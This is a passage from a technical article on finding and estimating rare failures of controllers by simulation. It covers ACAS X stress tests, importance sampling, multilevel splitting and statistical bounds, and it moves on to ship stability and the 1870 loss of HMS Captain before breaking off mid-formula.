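Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward for a failed run is *R<sub>E</sub>* plus the logarithm of the density of the whole disturbance sequence. If *R<sub>E</sub>* is large enough, any failure gets a higher reward than any safe run, and the most likely failure gets the highest. If *R<sub>E</sub>* is too small, the adversary may get a higher reward by leaving the weather calm. The miss distance guides the adversary before it finds a failure.

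Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution. A gust *z* standard deviations from the average lowers the reward by *z*<sup>2</sup>/2 compared with an average one. If a single gust of six standard deviations capsizes the boat, it lowers the reward by 18. If three gusts of two standard deviations also capsize it, they lower the reward by 2 each, or 6 in total. The second sequence has a density e<sup>12</sup>, or about 160,000, times higher, so the adversary gets a higher reward for it even if the boat rolls less violently.

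"Likely" here means likely under the nominal distribution. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, given the state of the simulation. If real gusts cluster but the modeled gusts do not, the search will treat a squall as far less likely than it is.

### The ACAS X stress tests

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Its developers had computed its advice by optimisation on a probabilistic model of encounters, rather than by training a neural network. But the testers had only a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so they faced the same black-box problem as they would with a neural network.

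They could not observe or set that state, so the adversary chose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Each seed made the simulator draw one set of pilot manoeuvres from its usual distribution, and replaying the seeds reproduced the encounter. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that the sensor, aircraft and pilot models were too complicated to control one by one, which was another reason to use seeds. The search built a tree of seed sequences and concentrated on branches with high rewards, adding a bonus for branches it had rarely tried.

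A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a model based on radar data, and ran 2,000 simulations of each. They found near collisions in 18 of these encounters, and in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 simulations of each. Random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time as the adversary. These counts are not collision rates, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then steered the pilots.

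Several of the failures depended on timing. Simulated pilots took five seconds to react to a first instruction, and in one encounter the aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay, so the pilot who followed the instruction to climb started from below the other aircraft. With three aircraft, conflicting coordination messages could lead the system to give all three the same climb rate, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The ACAS X team already knew about this weakness and was working on it. One encounter with matching climb rates had a probability density nearly six billion times that of another failure, in which two aircraft trapped a third between them.

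The testers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making only one of them fail. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided, and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. In some of the 28, ACAS X issued its instructions later than TCAS. Later instructions reduce unnecessary alerts but leave less time to respond when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Much larger random simulations, which are better evidence of the overall benefit, estimated a 17% to 54% reduction in near-collision probability.

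The simulation assumed perfect sensors and fully obedient pilots, which made it easier than real flight in some respects. It also left out the early traffic alerts that would have prevented some of the sudden manoeuvres.

Lee and colleagues reported the failures to the developers, and RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that ACAS Xa, the version Lee and colleagues tested, also went through two major developmental flight tests and a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States. Such developmental tests use scripted encounters to find problems, not to show that a system meets its safety requirements.

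### Sampling many different failures

An adversary that has found one high-reward failure gets little extra reward for finding others. Delecki and colleagues address this with a diffusion model, a type of neural network often used to generate images by gradually removing noise. Their model generates disturbance sequences for a requested robustness value.

The procedure starts by simulating random disturbances from the nominal distribution. It keeps the 30% or 50% with the lowest robustness values and trains the diffusion model on those. It then samples new sequences from the model, conditioned on robustness values between the current threshold and failure, simulates them, lowers the threshold and trains again. The model can retain several kinds of failure from round to round because it learns a distribution rather than a single best sequence.

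Delecki and colleagues tested the method on five problems, including an F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system with 1,200 disturbance values per run. They report that it found more varied failures, and matched the true distribution more closely, than adaptive stress testing or a simpler sampling method. For the lunar lander, they allowed 100,000 simulations, in which random search would have found 0.06 failures on average. Their reference failure probability for a two-dimensional example looks wrong, because they list 3.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> but their own definition gives 3.6 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

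*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model trained to generate failures of a self-driving car at a four-way intersection. The model works from any initial traffic state and needs no recorded accidents. A collection of failures is more useful to a designer than one worst case because it shows whether the failures have a common cause. However, each kind of failure may be more or less common in the collection than in real operation, so estimating a failure probability from the collection requires further weighting.

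### What a search proves

Replaying a failure proves that the controller fails in the simulator. Whether the real boat would also capsize depends on how accurate the simulator is in those conditions. The replay is necessary because search tools can report failures incorrectly. FalCAuN, another competition entry, evaluates requirements only at discrete times, and the organisers' checker could not confirm some of the failures it reported.

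A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that when their search returns no near collision, either none is possible from that starting position or the algorithm missed one. The rule of three doesn't help, because it requires independent runs drawn from the nominal distribution, and a search tool chooses each run based on earlier ones. Failure-free runs from a search tool therefore don't put an upper bound on the failure probability, even if the tool is far better than random sampling at finding failures.

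Random simulations can be misleading if their inputs come from the wrong distribution. None of the 15,000 random simulations broke the car's speed requirement, which implies a failure probability below 0.02% for throttle and brake settings drawn that way, but a real driver can break the requirement by holding the accelerator down.

One competition tool, Part-X, attaches a guarantee to its search by dividing the input space into regions and estimating, with 95% confidence, what share of the space leads to failure. For CC4 it found no failures and put the upper bound on that share at zero, yet ForeSee and CRLFal found violations of the same requirement in eight runs out of ten. In three other cases Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found failures itself. Khandait and colleagues publish these bounds without analysing them in depth, and an assessor should not rely on them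 as they stand.

Engineers can test the search tool by planting known faults in the controller, such as a reversed rudder command in one narrow range of wave periods, and counting how many the tool finds. If the count is high, a later search that finds nothing is stronger evidence that the controller is sound, at least for faults like the planted ones.

### Measuring coverage

If a search finds no failures, testers want to know how well its runs filled the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe two measures of this. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test run. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between a region's share of the runs and its share of the volume. If the steepest quarter of the wave range receives only 5 of 100 runs, the discrepancy is at least 0.20. Coverage, defined as one minus the discrepancy, is then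 at most 0.80.

Both measures become impractical as the number of disturbances grows. If the boat capsizes only when each of ten disturbances lies in a particular fifth of its range, the dangerous region fills about one ten-millionth of the space, and a search with a good coverage score can easily miss it. Both measures also give regions of equal volume equal weight, regardless of how often those conditions occur at sea.

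For long runs, testers can instead measure coverage, the share of the boat's states (combinations of roll, heading, speed and so on) that the runs have visited. Some combinations are physically impossible, so coverage may never approach 100%. Testers can therefore stop when more runs hardly increase coverage, but coverage may also level off because the search is stuck.

### Repairing the failures that a tool finds

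Developers retrain a controller on the failures they find, then run the search again. After several rounds the tool may find nothing more, but this may only mean that the developers have fitted the controller to the tool, not that the controller is safe. Suppose a controller has ten equally likely ways to capsize and the tool can find six. Once the developers repair those six, the tool finds no more failures, but 40% of the original risk remains, along with any new faults from retraining.

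On CC4, for example, a developer who relied on ConBO-LS would have found nothing to repair, although two other tools found failures in most of their runs. The repairs are still worth making, but the final assessment should use a search tool that played no part in training, as well as fresh random runs from the nominal distribution, which at least give a valid bound. Developers can also use the side-by-side search of Lee and colleagues to look for conditions where the retrained controller fails but the previous version did not.

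## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Falsification finds ways to capsize the cargo boat, but not their probability. Plain sampling, which draws runs from the nominal distribution and counts the failures, does give that probability, but slowly. After *N* runs, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the true failure probability *P*<sub>fail</sub>, is about

√[(1 − *P*<sub>fail</sub>) / (*N* *P*<sub>fail</sub>)].

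If *P*<sub>fail</sub> is 1 in 100,000, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes 10 million runs. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting can sometimes reach a similar precision with thousands of runs. They can also give an estimate that looks precise but is far too low, because it leaves out any kind of failure that testers never sample.

### Importance sampling

The boat in the earlier example meets steep following seas on one passage in 1,000 and capsizes on half of those passages, so its failure rate is 1 in 2,000. Testers who know that steep seas are dangerous can simulate them in half of their runs. In 1,000 runs, the boat capsizes about 250 times. Because steep seas are 500 times as frequent in these runs as in reality, the testers weight each capsize by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, with a relative error of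 about 5%. Plain sampling would need about 670,000 runs for the same precision.

In general, testers draw the disturbance sequence **x** from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the nominal distribution *p*. The weight of a run is

*w*(**x**) = *p*(**x**) / *q*(**x**),

and the estimate is the average of *w*(**x**) *I*(**x**), where *I* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe run. Its expected value is

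∫ *I*(**x**) [*p*(**x**)/*q*(**x**)] *q*(**x**) d**x** = ∫ *I*(**x**) *p*(**x**) d**x** = *P*<sub>fail</sub>.

The proposal cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased. If testers repeated the whole campaign many times, their estimates would average to the true probability. This requires only that *q* give some probability to every failure that *p* allows.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the ideal proposal, *I*(**x**) *p*(**x**) / *P*<sub>fail</sub>. It produces only failures, with the same relative frequencies as in real operation. Every weight then equals *P*<sub>fail</sub>, so a single run gives the exact answer. Testers cannot use this proposal directly because it contains *P*<sub>fail</sub>, the number they want to estimate. In most practical methods, they try to approximate this proposal instead.

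### Weights that vary too much

The variance of the estimate is

(average of *w* *I* under *p* − *P*<sub>fail</sub><sup>2</sup>) / *N*,

so it is large when some failures have large weights. These are the failures that testers sample less often than they occur in service.

For example, the boat might also capsize on one in 10,000 passages in ordinary seas, which raises its true failure rate to 0.0006. Half of the 1,000 runs are in ordinary seas, with a weight of about 2 each. In 95% of campaigns, none of these runs fails, and the estimate stays near 0.0005. In the other 5%, a single failure adds 2/1,000, raising the estimate to 0.0025. The estimates are correct on average over many campaigns, but each one is either somewhat too low or about four times too high. If only 1% of the runs had been in ordinary seas, one failure there would have raised the estimate to 0.1.

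Long runs make the problem worse because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If a passage has 120 independent, normally distributed gusts and a tester raises the mean of each by only half a standard deviation, half of the resulting weights are below 3 in 10 million, although their average is 1. Nearly all of that average comes from sequences so rare under the proposal that a realistic campaign never draws them.

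A defensive mixture limits the damage. Testers draw a share *α* of the runs from a distribution *s* aimed at failures and the rest from the nominal distribution:

*q*(**x**) = *α* *s*(**x**) + (1 − *α*) *p*(**x**).

Since *q* is never smaller than (1 − *α*) *p*, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*). This cap is 2 when *α* = 0.5 and 10 when *α* = 0.9. With a lower cap, testers do fewer runs in the conditions where they expect failures.

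### The cross-entropy method

Engineers rarely know the dangerous conditions well enough to write down a proposal. The cross-entropy method starts from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. It needs a score that shows how close each run came to failure, like the robustness value. O'Kelly and colleagues use these steps:

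1. Simulate a batch of runs from the current distribution.
2. Keep the worst-scoring few per cent, or all the failures once they make up more than that share.
3. Weight the kept runs by *p*/*q* and fit the parameters to them.
4. Repeat for a set number of rounds, then estimate *P*<sub>fail</sub> from a fresh sample.

Suppose one gust decides each passage, and the boat capsizes if the gust is more than four standard deviations above average. The true probability of capsizing is 3.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. In the first round, the strongest 10% of gusts are those above 1.28 standard deviations. Their average, 1.76, becomes the new mean. The second round moves the mean to 3.32 and the third to 4.23. About 59% of the gusts drawn from this last distribution capsize the boat, and 1,000 runs give a relative error of 6.7%, which plain sampling would need 7 million runs to match.

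The gains are smaller for real systems. O'Kelly and colleagues simulated a learned driving controller on a 2-kilometre stretch of motorway with five other cars, which were driven by a network trained on traffic videos. The search covered about 500 quantities, mostly the weights of that network, and scored each run by its shortest time to collision. Their method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling.

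For a controller without cameras, 100,000 weighted runs gave a rate of 19.8 ± 8.9 dangerous events per million, while the same number of plain runs gave 20 ± 14. But the testers had also used 500,000 simulations to learn the proposal, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If they had used all 600,000 simulations for plain sampling, the standard error would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate. For a camera-based controller, whose simulations were about 15 times slower, they needed only 20,000 simulations to learn the proposal. Even counting those simulations, weighted sampling was more precise, with a standard error of 18 per million compared with the roughly 29 that 70,000 plain runs would have given.

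### Learning from weaker controllers

If a test reports only pass or fail, it doesn't show how close a controller came to failing, so near misses can't guide the search for failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) solved this by using earlier versions of the same controller, which fail far more often than the finished one, and often from similar starting conditions. They fitted a neural network to the training records to predict the probability of failure, *f*(**x**), from a starting condition **x**.

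Because chance still affected each run after it started, the best proposal is proportional to *p*(**x**) √*f*(**x**). A starting condition that always leads to a fall gets ten times as many runs as an equally common one that leads to a fall 1% of the time. To sample from this proposal, the program draws ordinary starting conditions and accepts each one with probability √*f*(**x**). Rejected conditions take almost no computation, since the program never simulates them.

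One of the test systems was a simulated humanoid body that had learned to stand. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes, as many as in training, would still have had a 7% chance of including no falls. The directed search found a fall after a median of 33 episodes. This took six minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing.

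Finding a fall is easier than estimating how often falls happen. To estimate a humanoid's fall rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes with their method, compared with 510,000 with plain sampling. For a simulated racing car, they needed 750 episodes with their method and 11,000 with plain sampling. They also checked the humanoid's rate with 20 million episodes of plain sampling, so they have good evidence that their method found the important failures for the humanoid.

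The testers also compared 50 humanoid controllers from different stages of training. After 500,000 plain episodes, 36 had never fallen, so the testers could not have ranked them from those episodes. Using the weighted estimates, they picked a controller more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling.

This approach depends on the finished controller failing in ways that resemble its earlier failures. A simpler method replayed the starting conditions that had caused falls during training. It found no falls for one of the five humanoid controllers tested, because that controller had learned to handle those conditions.

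### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting leaves the weather at its nominal probabilities and breaks a capsizing into smaller steps. Suppose the boat fails if its roll exceeds 50°. Before that, it must pass 20°, 28°, 36° and 43°, so

*P*<sub>fail</sub> = *P*(20°) × *P*(28° | 20°) × *P*(36° | 28°) × *P*(43° | 36°) × *P*(50° | 43°),

where *P*(28° | 20°) is the probability that a run which has reached 20° goes on to reach 28°.

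Testers simulate 1,000 passages and save the complete state of the simulator whenever one reaches 20°. If 100 passages reach 20°, the first factor is 0.1. Testers then start 1,000 new runs from the 100 saved states, with fresh random waves, and count how many reach 28°. If every step has a probability of 0.1, multiplying the probabilities of five steps gives 10<sup>−5</sup> after 5,000 runs.

In the ideal case, where all runs are independent, the squared relative errors of the steps add up. Each step contributes (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The total is 0.045, so the relative error is √0.045, or about 21%. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 million runs to reach the same error.

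*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed levels, which testers choose in advance, from adaptive levels, which the program sets as it runs. *Subset simulation*, a related method, normally uses adaptive levels. According to *SCARCE* (2026), each new level is set so that a fixed fraction of the current samples passes it. Testers therefore don't have to guess which roll angles give steps of about 0.1.

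If all the randomness lies in the starting conditions, restarting a saved run would only repeat it. Subset simulation instead makes small random changes to starting conditions whose runs reached the previous level, and keeps a change only if the new run also reaches that level. This produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each sample depends on the one before.

In practice the runs are not independent. Ten runs that start from one saved state share the same load and the same position on the wave, and neighbouring samples in a Markov chain are nearly identical. If this dependence makes the 1,000 runs at each of the last four steps only as informative as 250 independent ones, the error rises from 21% to about 40%. Reducing the error to 21% again would take about 17,000 runs in total, still far fewer than 2.2 million.

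In the worst case, whether the boat capsizes depends entirely on the storm drawn at the start of the passage. Copying a run then adds no information, and the testers have only their original 1,000 passages, with a 1% chance that at least one of them includes a capsizing.

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this dependence in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. Their method replaces the hard levels with a gradual penalty that multiplies the probability density of a safe run by exp(−*β* *d*), where *d* is the run's distance from failure. The program raises *β* in stages, which moves the samples towards failure. It also uses the slope of the score to steer the samples, and a neural network to reshape the space so that the Markov chain can cross it more easily.

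The table gives the relative error of three methods over ten trials, with the same number of simulations for each (50,000–100,000, depending on the system).

| System | *P*<sub>fail</sub> | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car climbing out of a valley | 1.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 49% | 74% | 31% |
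| Racing controller A | 2.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing controller B | 9.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting worked well for the rocket but did worse than plain sampling for the car in the valley. The car's failures formed a thin, sharply curved region of starting conditions, and the Markov chain had difficulty moving through it. (Other researchers had proved that this car's controller meets its requirement when it starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave it a slight random push.)

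The two racing controllers had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but A scored catastrophically low about 2.6 times as often as B. Their reference values are uncertain because they come from only 2 million plain runs, and the errors in the table cover only the variation between trials.

### Proposals that respond to the machine's state

A fixed proposal adds the same kind of gust whether the boat is upright or already heeling. A better one depends on the current state *s*. Corso and colleagues give the ideal rule for a simulator whose next state *s*′ depends only on the present state and disturbance:

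*q*(*x* | *s*) = *p*(*x* | *s*) × *P*<sub>fail</sub>(*s*′) / *P*<sub>fail</sub>(*s*).

Here *P*<sub>fail</sub>(*s*) is the probability that a run in state *s* will end in failure. The weight of one step is *P*<sub>fail</sub>(*s*) / *P*<sub>fail</sub>(*s*′). When the program multiplies the weights of all the steps in a failed run, the intermediate probabilities cancel, leaving only the failure probability at the start. All failures from the same start therefore have the same weight, however long the run. This would solve the problem of the 120 gusts, but it requires knowing the failure probability in every state.

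*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) approximates the rule with neural networks that take the current state and return the mean and spread of the next disturbance. The program keeps a set of runs that failed or came close. It generates new runs, replaces old ones with a probability that depends on their weights, and trains the networks on the updated set. At the start, when hardly any runs have failed, a smooth score gives near misses partial credit.

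The experiments covered a pendulum, a car at a pedestrian crossing, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. With 50,000 simulations per estimate, the estimates were off by an average of 6–18% for the new method, 28–81% for plain sampling and 22–113% for a version of the cross-entropy method that ignored the state. For the F-16, the networks learned to introduce errors into the measured roll angle just before the aircraft began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

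These are the best results among the methods described so far for long runs with many disturbances, but the reference values are too imprecise to judge them exactly. The pendulum's reference value came from 10 million plain runs with about 196 failures, so its standard error is 7%, about as large as the new method's average error.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) also tested directed sampling on a commercial self-driving truck in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They disturbed the truck's position measurements in simulation while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. There were no collisions in 2,000 plain simulations. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a diffusion model caused one in nine of another 300 runs. The researchers judged four of those nine collisions unavoidable and attributed the other five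 to the truck's planner.

Neither share is a failure probability. To convert the nine collisions into an estimate, testers would need the probability of the diffusion model generating each disturbance sequence, which the model does not directly provide. The noise distribution was also a deliberately pessimistic limit based on a sensor requirement, not a measurement of the truck's sensors. The plain runs support a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the collision probability under that noise.

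### Failures that the sampling misses

Suppose that, in the example with a single gust, a gust from the opposite side is just as dangerous. The true failure probability is then 6.3 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, twice the earlier value. If the search has settled on gusts from one side, with a mean of 4.23 standard deviations, the chance of drawing a dangerous gust from the other side is about 1 in 10<sup>16</sup> per run. The estimate will be 3.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, half the true value. The calculated error will still be 6.7%, because the program computes it only from the runs it has, and none of them includes a failure caused by a gust from the other side.

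In Delecki and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the pendulum could fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy method learned a proposal distribution that pushed it only one way. The resulting estimates were 54% too low on average and varied little between trials, so repeating the calculation would have increased the testers' confidence in a wrong answer. Plain sampling was much less precise, but the variation between its trials made that visible.

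Such an estimate is still unbiased in theory, because a normal distribution gives every gust some probability. Very rarely, a campaign would include one of the missing failures, with a weight so large that it would raise the average across campaigns to the correct value. In practice, nearly every campaign gives a result that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to the outputs of language models, calls the cause under-coverage and warns that the estimator can collapse even when the proposal produces more failures.

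Splitting can also miss failures. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) points out that the Markov chains can get trapped in one part of the space when there are several separate failure regions. To counter this, the paper's method keeps samples in several directions at every level. The choice of score can also hide failures. If testers rank runs by roll angle, splitting will concentrate on runs where the boat heels further and further, and may discard a run where the boat is upright but about to broach.

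Another remedy is to build the proposal from several distributions, each of which can move to a different failure region. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate results with such a mixture for probabilities from 10<sup>−2</sup> down to 10<sup>−5</sup>. The mixture's advantage over two competing methods grew as failures became rarer. A mixture can still miss a failure region if none of its distributions comes near it, and testers cannot tell from the estimate whether this has happened.

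A defensive mixture can sample every region, but it rarely samples the neglected ones. If half of 1,000 runs come from the nominal distribution, the chance that any of them contains a dangerous gust from the neglected side is 1.6%. However, the weight cap limits how much a single missing failure can add to the average, which makes it possible to calculate an upper bound that allows for unseen failures.

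### A bound for weighted runs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues from Berkeley and DNV (2026) derive such a bound in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. They start with a set of initial conditions that are safe according to a simplified model, then estimate how often those conditions prove unsafe in a more detailed simulator.

A Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that Bayesian optimisation usually fits, guides the first stage. It learns from tests labelled 0 for safe and 1 for failed. To choose the next test, the program looks for the lowest value of

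|*m* − 0.5| − *κσ*,

where *m* is the predicted label, *σ* its uncertainty and *κ* a setting that controls how much the uncertainty counts. With *κ* = 2, a point on the predicted boundary (*m* = 0.5, *σ* = 0.1) scores −0.2, and so does a point that looks safe but is poorly known (*m* = 0.1, *σ* = 0.3). Now and then the program picks a point at random, so that it doesn't stay at the first boundary it finds.

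In the second stage, the program encloses the predicted failures in a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and spreads the targeted share *α* of the runs evenly over it. The remaining runs come from the nominal distribution. If *Z̄* is the weighted estimate, *V* the sample variance of the weighted results and *W* = 1/(1 − *α*) the weight cap, then with confidence 1 − *β* the failure probability is at most

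*Z̄* + √[2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*] + 7*W* ln(2/*β*) / [3(*N* − 1)].

The second term accounts for the variation visible in the sample. The third accounts for rare, heavily weighted failures that the sample may not contain. Dietrich and colleagues get the formula by dividing the weighted results by *W* and applying a known inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. The bound remains valid even if the polytope doesn't contain every failure, though a poor search makes it looser.

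Their first test was a car with adaptive cruise control that must brake behind another. They computed the supposedly safe set for braking at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated braking at only 3. The true failure probability, estimated from 100 million plain runs, was 0.00845, and the failures lay in a small region at the edge of the set. As the number of runs *N* grew, the gap between their bound and the true value shrank roughly as 1/*N*. The gap for the plain bound, which uses only the count of failures, shrank roughly as 1/√*N* and fluctuated more.

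The faster rate will not last. With *α* = 0.5, 95% confidence and a perfect polytope, the third term is larger than the second until about 570,000 runs. Until then, the bound improves quickly mainly because it started with a large allowance for unseen failures. After that, the second term is larger, and it also shrinks as 1/√*N*.

The second test used a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, whose state has 12 variables. It had to be above 0.92 metres within one second and stay there, without exceeding 1.5 metres, until the end of a five-second flight. With a million runs, *α* = 0.15 and *β* = 10<sup>−6</sup>, Dietrich and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.0138. Plain sampling gave 0.0143, and the true value was about 0.0137.

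The polytope did not contain all the failures, so the improvement does not depend on a perfect search. However, the figure of 0.0138 is surprisingly good, because with these settings the formula gives about 0.0139 on average even if the targeted runs match the failures perfectly. Rounding and a favourable sample could explain the difference, but the true advantage over plain sampling may be a little smaller than published.

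### Where the bound beats plain sampling

Failures are not rare in either system. The car fails about once in 118 runs, and the quadrotor fails about 13,700 times in a million plain runs. DNV writes that the approach can substantially improve efficiency when failures are very rare, but this can hold only for the estimate, not for the certified bound.

At 95% confidence, the third term alone is 8.6 *W*/(*N* − 1), where *W* is always greater than 1, while a plain test with no failures gives a bound of only 3/*N*. The table compares the two methods for 100,000 runs, with *α* = 0.15 and targeted runs that match the failures perfectly. Both bounds are in failures per 100,000 runs, and the plain bound assumes that the number of failures is close to the expected number.

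| True failure rate | Failures in a plain test | Plain bound | Weighted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 4.7 | 11.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17.0 | 20.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 118 | 112 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1,053 | 1,030 |

The weighted bound is tighter than the plain bound only in the last two rows, where plain sampling already finds many failures. Even with a weight cap barely above 1, it cannot be tighter until a plain test of the same size would contain about 18 failures. The comparison also does not count the simulations that the Gaussian process needs to find the failure region.

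A better inequality could reduce the factor of 8.6, but not below 3 in general. If the targeted runs miss a failure region, only the (1 − *α*)*N* nominal runs can reveal it. Those runs can rule out the region with 95% confidence only if its probability is at least 3/((1 − *α*)*N*), which equals 3*W*/*N*, so the bound cannot be lower than that. Any method that gives a tighter bound for very rare failures must therefore assume something about where the failures are.

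That assumption can be reasonable. An engineer may know from the physics of the hull that more wind from one side never helps the boat, or may have searched the same region with several independent tools. But the assumption should appear in the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough, because the estimated failure probability depends on it as much as on the runs.

Reporting known and unknown failures separately shows how much risk importance sampling could miss. Suppose importance sampling puts the known ways of capsizing at 2 in a million passages, and 30,000 separate plain runs show no capsizing of any other kind. Unknown kinds could still have a combined probability of up to 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times the known risk. More importance-sampling runs would make the first number more precise without changing the second. To lower the second, testers need more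 plain runs, a physical argument that no other kind of capsizing exists, or a justified extrapolation from milder motions by extreme value theory.

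## Capsizing: how naval architects assess an event too rare to observe

Undamaged ships in normal service almost never capsize, so naval architects have long had to extrapolate from milder motions. Belenky, Weems and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of probability of capsizing with split-time method*, warn that estimating the probability of capsizing by direct simulation could take many thousands or even millions of hours. Stability assessment therefore starts with the shape of the hull and uses simulation later.

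### The righting-arm curve

When a ship heels (leans to one side), its weight still acts downwards through its centre of gravity. The centre of the underwater part of the hull moves towards the lower side, and buoyancy pushes upwards there. The horizontal distance between the two forces is the righting arm, written GZ. Multiplied by the ship's weight, it gives the moment that turns the ship upright. At small heel angles *φ*,

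GZ = GM sin *φ*,

where GM, the metacentric height, depends on the hull's shape and the height of its centre of gravity.

The righting arm usually stops growing around the angle where the edge of the deck goes under water, then shrinks to zero at the angle of vanishing stability. Past that angle, weight and buoyancy turn the ship further over until it floats upside down.

In a wind, a ship can capsize before it reaches that angle. The illustrative hull described earlier has no righting arm left at 60°. With a GM of 0.8 metres, its largest righting arm is 0.32 metres, at 35°. A steady side wind with a heeling arm of 0.20 metres heels the ship to 15°, where the two arms are equal. They are equal again at 51°, and if a wave rolls the ship past that angle, the wind pushes it over. If the same wind hits the upright ship as a sudden gust, the ship swings to 34° (ignoring damping) before it rolls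 back.

### HMS Captain and HMS Monarch

In 1870 the Royal Navy had two new turret ships that also carried a full set of sails. HMS Monarch's deck was 4.3 metres above the water, and HMS Captain's was only 2.0 metres. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The turret ship HMS ‘Captain’*, poor supervision of weights made the Captain much heavier than planned, and its centre of gravity rose by about ten inches (25 centimetres) during construction.

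Raising the centre of gravity by 0.25 metres shortens the righting arm by 0.25 sin *φ* metres, which is about 6 centimetres at 15° of heel. This loss mattered for the Captain because its righting arm was short. The naval history blog Naval Gazing gives its maximum as about 0.2 metres, at 15°, compared with 0.5 metres at 40° for the Monarch. Other accounts put the Captain's maximum at 21° and its angle of vanishing stability at 54.5°.

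On the night of 6 September 1870, both ships were sailing off Cape Finisterre in a squadron of eleven when a gale rose. Shortly after midnight the Captain was heeling at about 18°, close to the peak of its curve. It then capsized, killing nearly 500 people, while the Monarch and the rest of the squadron survived. *The loss of HMS Captain in 1870* calls the storm moderate and says it gave the other ships no problems, although some reported winds of up to Force 11. Naval Gazing (2021) puts the Captain's point of no return at 34°, well below 54.5°, presumably because the wind was still pressing on the sails, as in the example above.

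The Captain had done well in its trials and completed voyages to Vigo and Gibraltar. On 29 July the Navy had also carried out an inclining test, which locates the centre of gravity by moving weights across the deck and measuring the heel. The results were published after the ship had left on its last voyage. Those harbour measurements were better evidence about capsizing than the successful voyages, because they made it possible to calculate the ship's margin of stability.

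The Captain would have failed two of today's mandatory stability tests. The 2008 Intact Stability Code, which the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MSIS43 Intact Stability* (2023) reproduces in full, requires a righting arm of at least 0.20 metres at some angle of 30° or more, and the righting arm must reach its maximum at 25° or more.

### Three ways to capsize in waves

A righting-arm curve normally describes a ship in calm water. MarineLink points out that repeated accidents in recent decades have cast doubt on whether static criteria based on this curve leave enough margin in waves.

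One danger is losing stability on a wave crest. When the crest of a wave about as long as the ship is amidships, the bow and stern are over the troughs. On many hulls this makes the hull narrower at the waterline, which shrinks the righting arm. Belenky and colleagues simulated a naval research hull with sides that slope inwards above the water. In calm water, its maximum righting arm was about 0.75 metres at 46°, and its range of stability exceeded 90°. In waves from behind and to one side, the righting arm briefly disappeared at every angle, and five seconds later the ship had rolled to 40°.

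Parametric roll needs no sideways push from the waves. The righting arm shrinks on each crest and grows in each trough. If the ship meets two waves in every roll cycle, it can swing out while its stability is weak and come back while it is strong, so each swing is larger than the last. For small angles, if GM varies by a fraction *h* either side of its average, the roll grows in proportion to

exp[(*h*/4 − *ζ*) *ω* *t*],

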